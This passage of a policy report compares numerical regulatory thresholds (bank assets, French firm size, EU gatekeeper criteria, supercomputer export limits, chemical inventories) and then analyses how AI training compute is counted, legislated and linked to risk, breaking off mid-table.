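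Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and more than 90% of its deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank, with about $110 billion in assets, failed that weekend, and First Republic, with about $230 billion, failed on 1 May. All three were above the 2010 threshold and below the 2018 one. For the first two, the government used an emergency power reserved for threats to the whole financial system to protect every depositor, so by its own judgement the 2018 threshold had excluded banks that belonged in the regulated class.

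It is less clear that the old threshold would have saved these banks. The Fed's review, published in April 2023, estimated that under the earlier rules Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, which would have given supervisors a reason to step in. But the Fed could have kept those rules for banks of that size and chose not to. Its 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so it would not have exposed a bank that rising rates were ruining. Signature and First Republic had no holding company, so most of section 165 would not have applied to them at any threshold.

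Total assets were a poor proxy for what went wrong, because a bank of any size can rely on nervous, uninsured depositors. The case against the 2018 change is still fairly good, because even a crude threshold subjects the banks it covers to some scrutiny.

### Crowding below the line

The first bank threshold, set at $50 billion in assets, also changed behaviour. New York Community Bancorp, whose assets were close to that amount, sold loans for several years to stay below it. This is only one example, and the best measurement of the effect comes from French labour law.

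Many French labour rules applied only to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a special procedure for larger redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, estimates the cost of these rules using records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In those records, firms with 49 employees outnumbered firms with 50 by well over two to one.

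To estimate a cost from that gap, the economists needed to know how many firms of each size there would have been without the rules. They assumed that better managers run bigger firms, and that the number of firms falls smoothly with size, forming a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If the rules act like a tax on labour from the fiftieth employee, the graph should change in two ways. Some firms that would have had slightly more than 50 employees stop at 49, which produces a bulge just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Larger firms pay the tax but employ fewer people than they otherwise would, so the straight line continues at a lower level. The economists could work out the size of the tax from the bulge and the drop in the line.

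They put it at 2.3% of labour costs, or about €920 a year for a worker who costs €40,000. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of national output, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Firms with just under 50 workers were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if capable managers were keeping their firms below the threshold.

These figures depend on the assumed straight line and on firms' own reports of their size. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu argued in 2022 that under-reporting explains a good part of the bulge. This matters to a regulator because audits can deal with false reports but not with a firm that really stops at 49.

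A cost of 2.3% is small, so a compute threshold with heavier duties could well produce the same crowding, a measurable example of Goodhart's law. It would be harder to detect, though, because the French estimate used many thousands of firms, whereas only a handful of AI models will come near a given threshold, too few to show a bulge. A regulator would have to ask developers why they stopped where they did.

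### Platforms and the rebuttable presumption

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses must go through to reach customers online. It defines gatekeepers by three substantive conditions and uses a number as a proxy for each.

| Condition | Number |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
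| Important gateway between businesses and their customers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | User figures met in each of the last three years |

A company that meets the numerical thresholds must notify the European Commission, which then presumes that the three conditions hold. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that they do not hold in its case. The law firm Noerr, in *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, describes this as a safeguard against "false positives", the companies that any numerical threshold will wrongly include.

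In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* notes that ByteDance was the only one that did not meet the turnover threshold, and that it qualified through its market value. ByteDance challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in July 2024.

ByteDance accepted that it met the numerical thresholds but disputed what they implied. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024), it argued that its value came mainly from China and that its low EU turnover showed a small impact in Europe. The judges replied that its value and its many European users together reflected its financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. ByteDance also said many TikTok users use other networks too, so businesses could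 reach them elsewhere. The judges pointed to TikTok's growth to half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and to the long hours young people spent on it. Finally, ByteDance described itself as a challenger whose rivals had copied its short videos. The judges said this had been true in 2018, but TikTok had since strengthened its position despite the copies.

Apple and Microsoft had more success. In February 2024, after an investigation of about five months, the Commission decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, although they met the numerical thresholds. Bing had millions of European users, but few businesses needed it to reach customers because Google was so far ahead. The user threshold doesn't measure this, because it counts a service's users without comparing the total with its competitors'.

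ByteDance appealed. CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* reports that at the hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyer said 70 to 80% of TikTok's users also used several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups might still depend on TikTok. In October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the EU's highest court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges have not yet ruled, but they follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

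The appeal is mainly about how strong a rebuttal must be. ByteDance wanted the Commission to have to open a full investigation whenever a company raised doubts. Biondi would require a "high degree of plausibility", with arguments that have no easily identifiable weakness. Once a company met that standard, the Commission would have to investigate. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, points out that this reverses ordinary EU competition law, where the authority has to prove its case and a company can bring new evidence as late as the court hearing. Under the DMA as Biondi reads it, the company has to make its case and send all its evidence with its first notification.

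This is hard on a company for which the numbers are a poor measure. But if any doubt led to an investigation, every large platform would ask for one, and the Commission would again have to judge companies one at a time. The duties also continue during litigation, since the General Court refused to suspend them for ByteDance. A weak challenge therefore doesn't delay the duties, which makes allowing challenges less risky.

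The Commission can also designate services that the thresholds wrongly exclude. In April 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold but more than enough business users. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports a similar preliminary view of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Neither service meets the thresholds, but the Commission considers them the two largest in the EU and thinks customers find it hard to leave.

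A law that sets a numerical threshold must also define what to count. Apple disputed the Commission's view that the versions of its App Store for phones, tablets, watches and other devices were one service. If they were separate, each would have to reach 45 million users by itself. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court sided with the Commission in July 2026 because every version connects app developers with users. The DMA also forbids companies from splitting a service to get below the thresholds. An AI law needs to define what counts as one model, since a developer could release several related models and count the training of each separately.

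### Supercomputers and the ageing of a number

American export law once used a measure very similar to a compute threshold. Fast computers help governments design nuclear weapons and break codes, so the United States wanted to keep them from certain buyers. It defined a fast computer by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) it could perform. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes the history of this threshold.

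| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Foreign buyers generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Foreign buyers generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in "tier 3" countries, such as China, India and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

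Military buyers in tier 3 had a lower threshold until August 2000. Even with the change of buyers, the threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 threshold.

Officials based the threshold on computers already on the market. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention reports that the 2002 threshold was based on a popular 32-processor server, which it allowed companies to sell. The GAO, Congress's audit office, complained more than once that the government considered which computers were already widely available but not which military uses it needed to prevent. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000.

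The second problem was that the rule applied to one machine at a time, which raising the threshold could not fix. A buyer could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the threshold was 28,000, and judged the controls ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO, however, that such clusters were harder to run than to build.

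The metric itself was also wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained why when it abandoned MTOPS on 24 April 2006, in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula rated a cluster of cheap processors as equal to a vector supercomputer, a specialised machine that performs one operation on many numbers at once and was much more useful for military research. It also counted short, low-precision operations, which ordinary chips could by then perform quickly for video and sound. Counting them could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two.

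The new formula counted only high-precision operations, in trillions per second, and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for the rest. The threshold was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The weights build a structural test into the threshold test, because they depend on the machine's design.

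A government-commissioned study called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, eleven years before it was replaced. Congress then wrote the metric into a 1998 statute, which required the president to justify each increase and, at first, to wait six months before it took effect. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the statute required him to keep them.

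GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also criticised the new threshold, finding no adequate record of why the government had chosen 0.75. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had attached extensive conditions to the export of 29 computers, and 28 of them would now need no licence. The Defense Department replied that nobody could list every military use and that computers lasted only three to six years. GAO answered that a machine too old for the American government might still be useful to another country.

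A training-compute threshold avoids one of these faults because the count covers every chip in the run, so clustering chips can't be used to evade it. Regulators could still count the wrong operations or rely on an outdated number.

Raising an outdated threshold, the usual remedy, may not work for AI, however. Export officials raised theirs each time computing became cheaper, and this gave up little, because foreign buyers could already get the computers elsewhere and an American licence no longer kept the machines from them. But lower training costs don't make a dangerous model safer, so an AI regulator that did the same could exempt models from testing just as they became common.

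### A list instead of a number

American chemicals law uses a novelty test instead of a numerical threshold. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list is new by definition, and a company must complete the agency's process before manufacturing it. The test is content-neutral and easy to apply, since a manufacturer only has to look up the chemical. The list also stays current, because the agency adds a chemical once a company has completed the process and started production.

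*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers whether a similar test could work for AI. A law could cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, and models would leave the class as they became familiar. This fits the word "frontier" better than a fixed number does, and it suits a law meant to monitor unfamiliar models.

However, every newly trained model is different, whereas two manufacturers can make the same chemical, so a literal list would treat every model as new, including the thousands of small ones that students train. The regulator would have to decide how different a model must be to count as new. According to the paper, it would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a power to classify models through a set procedure. One proxy would be more training compute than any model already assessed. If the largest assessed model had used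 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with 3 × 10²⁶ would be new, and after its assessment the threshold would rise to 3 × 10²⁶. This is still a compute threshold, but it rises as the regulator learns about larger models rather than on set dates. It would miss a small model that was novel because of its training method.

The chemicals list also shows the risk of a law treating the familiar as safe. The list began with about 62,000 substances already in use, including asbestos, and the agency had not first reviewed them for safety. The agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. A familiar AI model can likewise be dangerous, because it can still help someone make a weapon even when we understand how it does so. Novelty is a sensible trigger for a first assessment, but duties such as protecting a model against theft should last as long as the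 model is dangerous.

### What a compute threshold would inherit

These thresholds were useful because they settled most cases without argument. ByteDance litigated for three years without disputing its user numbers, and a French employer can count its workers to see whether it has 50. But this certainty depended on agreement about what to count. Apple disputed what made up one service, two of the failed banks were outside the rule because they had no holding company, and the export controls counted single machines when buyers were building clusters. An AI threshold could apply to a model, a training run or a family of models, and a drafter who doesn't specify which loses much of the benefit of using a number.

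Crowding and ageing call for different remedies. A developer who stops just below the threshold may have a model almost as capable as one just above it, so the regulator needs the power to bring in individual models. An outdated threshold misclassifies whole groups of models at once, so the regulator also needs the power to change the rule. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that this power cover the metric as well as its value. American export officials lacked the power to change their metric for years.

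A right of rebuttal only helps with over-inclusion. Microsoft had good reason to argue that Bing did not belong in the class, but a company left out of a class has no reason to volunteer evidence that it belongs there. The same limit applies to the EU's AI Act, which also has a presumption and a right of rebuttal. To find the models that a threshold misses, an authority needs the power to designate them, the staff to look for them and some willingness to act. The Fed had the power in 2019 but used it sparingly.

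## Measuring training compute for a legal threshold

Nobody can look up training compute in a finished AI model the way an export official could look up a computer's speed in the maker's specifications, because the model's parameter file doesn't record how many operations produced it. The number has to come from the developer's plans and logs. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no standard way to measure training compute. Two honest developers can therefore report different totals for similar runs. A drafter who wants to turn "large training run" into a test an official can check must choose a counting method and a list of what to include, as well as a number.

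### Estimating the count

The quickest estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

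Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well under half the American figure of 10²⁶.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its parameters. Many newer models are sparse. They divide most of their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few. For these models, N should include only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters. Mistral would have needed to train it on about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 340 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

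Without knowing how much data Mistral used, an outsider can still compare those two figures with the training data of other models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate the training compute of eight small models, two of which were trained on 36 trillion tokens each. A run of 34 trillion tokens is therefore quite ordinary, and Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the EU threshold. A run of 340 trillion would be more than nine times as long as either of those two, so the model's main training run almost certainly stayed below 10²⁶.

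The Commission's examples also show why lawmakers prefer compute to model size. One model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train because its developer used so much data. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and a tenth of the data, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text a model considers at once. The Commission says a developer can ignore this computation if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens, which is true of practically every modern language model. But the Commission takes the formula from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which compares one-twelfth of the number of tokens with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Width is usually in the thousands, so a model trained on very long documents can fail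 Kaplan's test, and the formula will then undercount its training compute.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time for Llama 3.1 405B. The chips had a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta put utilisation at around 40%. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the first method. It is not obvious which figure is right, since the chip time may include work that had to be repeated and the utilisation is an average.

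Utilisation is the easiest of these inputs to get wrong. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is working at less than half its peak speed. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, and the Commission lets developers leave these repeats out of the count.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the arithmetic. The old export metric overrated machines that did a lot of low-precision work because it measured speed, and a chip can perform more operations per second at low precision. The Commission instead counts total operations, and passing a token through a model takes the same number at any precision. A developer who switches to low-precision arithmetic therefore finishes sooner with about the same count.

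### The compute clauses

A numerical threshold in a definition may be necessary, so that no model below it belongs to the class, or sufficient, so that every model above it does. It may also create a rebuttable presumption of membership, as the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act do.

| Law | Compute clause | Job of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Necessary and sufficient for the reporting duty, as a placeholder |
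| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total for a general-purpose AI model | Rebuttable presumption; not necessary, because the Commission can also designate models |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations for a foundation model | Necessary, and sufficient for any foundation model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations for a foundation model | The same as in California |
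| South Korea's AI Basic Act, through its enforcement decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP in total for an AI system | Necessary but not sufficient |

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues, but they classify foundation models as frontier models by training compute alone.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*) and left the compute threshold to a decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft that applies safety duties to a system only if its training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and it also meets criteria announced by the science minister. The government said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Alongside the compute figure,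 the US International Trade Administration lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

The extra criteria can exempt a harmless model that used a great deal of compute, but they cannot cover a dangerous one that used less. The EU's presumption allows both corrections, but it leaves developers with some uncertainty. A developer at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP knows that it has no duty to notify the Commission yet, but it can't be sure that the Commission won't subject its model to the rules anyway.

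The clauses also differ in which operations they count. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't lower the count by switching from one kind to the other. Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations so, read literally, it would give a count of zero for a model trained entirely with integers. A drafter can avoid this problem without any drawback by writing just "operations". Heim and Koessler do so because, although most training now uses floating-point arithmetic, that could change.

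### Where 10²⁶ came from

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order gave no reason for setting it at 10²⁶. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, a few months before the order, gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. The drafters may have taken the number from that paper. It was also an obvious choice at the time because it was the lowest power of ten that no known model had reached.

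Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute doubles roughly every six months. The order's threshold was set at about twice the compute used to train the largest models then existing, so it would have begun to cover new models within about a year.

The placeholder threshold stayed in use after the order ended. California's legislature used the number in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53. New York uses it too, and South Korean officials took the American figure into account when they set their own. Because the later governments were mostly following the first, the agreement among the four is weak evidence that the number is right.

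The EU's lower figure of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, has a better-documented basis. The Commission first suggested 10²² in a working paper, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts. It then raised the figure tenfold because the models used to set it came from academic groups and research non-profits, which the Commission thought unrepresentative. The final guidelines print the calculations for eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters, so critics can dispute the basis for 10²³ in a way the American order did not allow.

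### What to include

Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They omit earlier test runs and any later training. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, instead counts all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data). SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

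Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold should count only pre-training compute. They said that the research linking compute to performance mostly measures pre-training, and that developers fine-tune a model so often that they would have to keep recounting. They also said that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

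Reinforcement learning has weakened that last argument. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If the two stages were about equal, a count that stopped after pre-training would miss about half the total. Recounting is also less of a burden than it was, because a developer that uses this much compute on a stage of training will plan and record it anyway.

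The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 are the most detailed attempt to list what counts as training compute. They do not bind courts, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines of 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but the 10²³ criterion it describes is the one from 2025. The general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, whereas the 10²³ figure includes only the operations that contribute directly to changing the parameters.

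**Synthetic data.** If a developer uses a model to generate training data and doesn't make the data public, the compute used to generate it counts, including the compute for any data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Generating data can account for most of the total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a second model of the same size on the best 1 trillion. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so it adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training on the selected data adds only 6 × 10²³.

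Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore reduce its compute count by publishing its synthetic data, though this would give the data to its competitors.

**Reinforcement learning.** The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the computing used to adjust the model's parameters plainly counts. On the natural reading, the computing used to generate the model's attempts also counts, including failed attempts, because the attempts are a kind of private synthetic data. The computing used to train a separate model to score the attempts does not count. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether "computing power for" it includes generating the attempts, which often takes more computing than adjusting the parameters.

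Developers can leave experiments out of the compute total if they improve a model only through what the staff learned from them. A run that the developer abandons and restarts from scratch should be exempt for the same reason. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts, because the new run inherits its parameters. Evaluations and safety testing are also exempt, so more testing doesn't bring a developer closer to the threshold.

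**Merged models.** Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models into one, and the guidelines count the compute that went into each. They don't explain what to do when the models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, makes three copies, trains each a little differently with another 5 × 10²³ FLOP per copy, and averages the results. Counting the shared run once gives a total of 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, while counting it three times gives 1.95 × 10²⁵, well above it. Counting it once is surely right, because the developer performed those operations only once, and the guidelines should say so.

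**Distillation.** The compute used to train a parent model doesn't count towards a model trained on its output. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 1 trillion tokens, then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them and 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 7.1 × 10²⁴. The new model falls below the EU threshold even though part of its ability comes from a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the parent's compute would be too broad, because it would put every small model distilled from a large one into the class, however little ability it gained from the larger model.

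The guidelines also define what counts as one model, at least when a single developer does the work. Everything the developer does to a model from the start of its large pre-training run belongs to the same model, so the developer can't restart the count by giving an improved version a new name. It must also keep counting after release, which goes somewhat further than recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". A developer that releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning would cross the threshold under the guidelines, but could cite the recital in its defence.

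### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that other companies trained. If every adaptation made the adapter responsible for the whole model, a firm that fine-tuned a model for an afternoon would take on the duties of a frontier developer. But exempting all adaptations would let a company transform a model without taking on any duties.

Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version is one too. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or further training on about 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold and says the rule is meant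 mainly for the future.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Meta had kept its figures secret, a company could have become a provider after training Llama on only 1.4 trillion tokens. The fallback gives companies a reason to ask the developer for the original figure, but it penalises them if the developer refuses.

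The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. This reasoning makes sense for small models but leads to an odd result for very large ones. If training the original model took 10²⁷ FLOP, another company could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify it without passing the one-third limit. That is 30 times the amount at which the AI Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk.

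*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model. This fixed limit is 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷. A drafter could combine fixed and proportional limits by making a company responsible once its fine-tuning compute exceeds a fixed amount or one-third of the original training compute, whichever is lower.

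SB 53 counts the original training run toward a model's compute, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is arguably a frontier model too. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning a frontier model for an afternoon therefore doesn't make a firm a frontier developer, and neither does using 9 × 10²⁵ operations to transform another company's model.

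Neither approach measures how much the modification changed what the model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using far less compute. A company could therefore make a model much more capable and stay below every limit described here.

### Checking the count

Under the AI Act, the developer must make the first estimate of training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain its calculation. If it expects to stay below the threshold, it must keep tracking its total compute.

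The Commission accepts any method that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which differ by 16%, would both pass. But if a developer reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, its actual compute could be on either side of the threshold. A developer with two defensible estimates, one on each side of the threshold, has a reason to prefer the lower one.

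Heim and Koessler are relaxed about this kind of error because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. This argument works well for the threshold as a whole, since it will rarely matter to the public whether a law reaches a given size of model in March or in May. It is less useful to a developer whose model is near the threshold and who needs to know whether it has a duty to notify. Disagreements about what to include can also produce much larger errors than the arithmetic does. Leaving out reinforcement learning could halve the count for a model like Grok 4, and the count for the merged model above changed by a factor of 2.6.

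Outsiders can check some counts. When a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta did, anyone can repeat the multiplication. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud companies that rent out chips could confirm how much computing a developer used without learning its technical secrets. A cloud company could tell from its records if a developer claimed only a tenth of its real chip time. But those records show how long the chips ran, and may not show whether they were training the model, running failed experiments or answering customers' questions. The records also don't help when a developer owns its data centres or spreads a run across several suppliers.

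A regulator therefore needs access to the developer's logs. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the state that it has passed 10²⁶, so the developer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the state's Attorney General would have to discover any wrong decision. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer for failing to notify it, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. They concerned safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data, so no public case has yet tested the Commission's tolerance of a 30% error.

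## How well training compute separates risky models from others

Measuring training compute exactly helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. When governments set their compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024, they had fairly good evidence that more compute made models more capable, but very little evidence about how capability led to harm. Developers have since found several ways to make models more capable without increasing training compute, so some of the research from those years is now mainly of historical interest.

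### What compute predicts

The evidence comes mainly from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that supplied the European Commission's counting formula, loss falls with compute roughly as

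L ∝ 1 / C^0.05

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so each extra zero cuts it by about 11%. The trend is regular enough for forecasting. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to smaller models and predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

Regulators, however, are concerned with a model's risk rather than its loss. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and they acknowledge that each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The true figures are unknown, and the correlation between capabilities and risk is the least studied.

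Capabilities also improve less smoothly than loss. Part of the unevenness comes from how people measure them. If a sum counts only when it is exactly right, gradual progress can look like a sudden jump. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that this unevenness undermines the case for any particular threshold. A legislature that picks 10²⁶ operations should know which dangerous abilities appear around that level, but researchers can't say. She adds that researchers often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models. But she reports that the ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Since writing code and attacking software draw on similar skills, compute may be a better guide to hacking risk than to some other risks.

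Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models often beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

These comparisons use parameters, but the laws count operations. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for the small Llama, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The small Llama thus had 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only about five times less compute. BLOOM, another of Hooker's large, weak models, has 176 billion parameters but was trained on so little data that its total was about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A compute count would have correctly ranked it below the small Llama. Falcon is still a counterexample, but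 a fivefold difference weakens the case for compute thresholds much less than a 22-fold one would.

Compute also has practical advantages that don't depend on how well it predicts risk. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so the law can require them to protect the model against theft during training. Large runs are also expensive, which keeps universities and small firms out of the regulated class. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments.

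### Drift below a fixed line

As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach the same performance at predicting standard texts halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. Their margin of error, 5 to 14 months, is equivalent to gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, the same range that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives for existing estimates.

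Later estimates are higher and less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after one developer has reached it. It found that other developers need 16 to 60 times less compute each year.

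If efficiency rises *g* times a year, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 takes 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. (No known model had used that much in October 2023, so the starting point is hypothetical.)

| Gain per year | FLOP needed in October 2026 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
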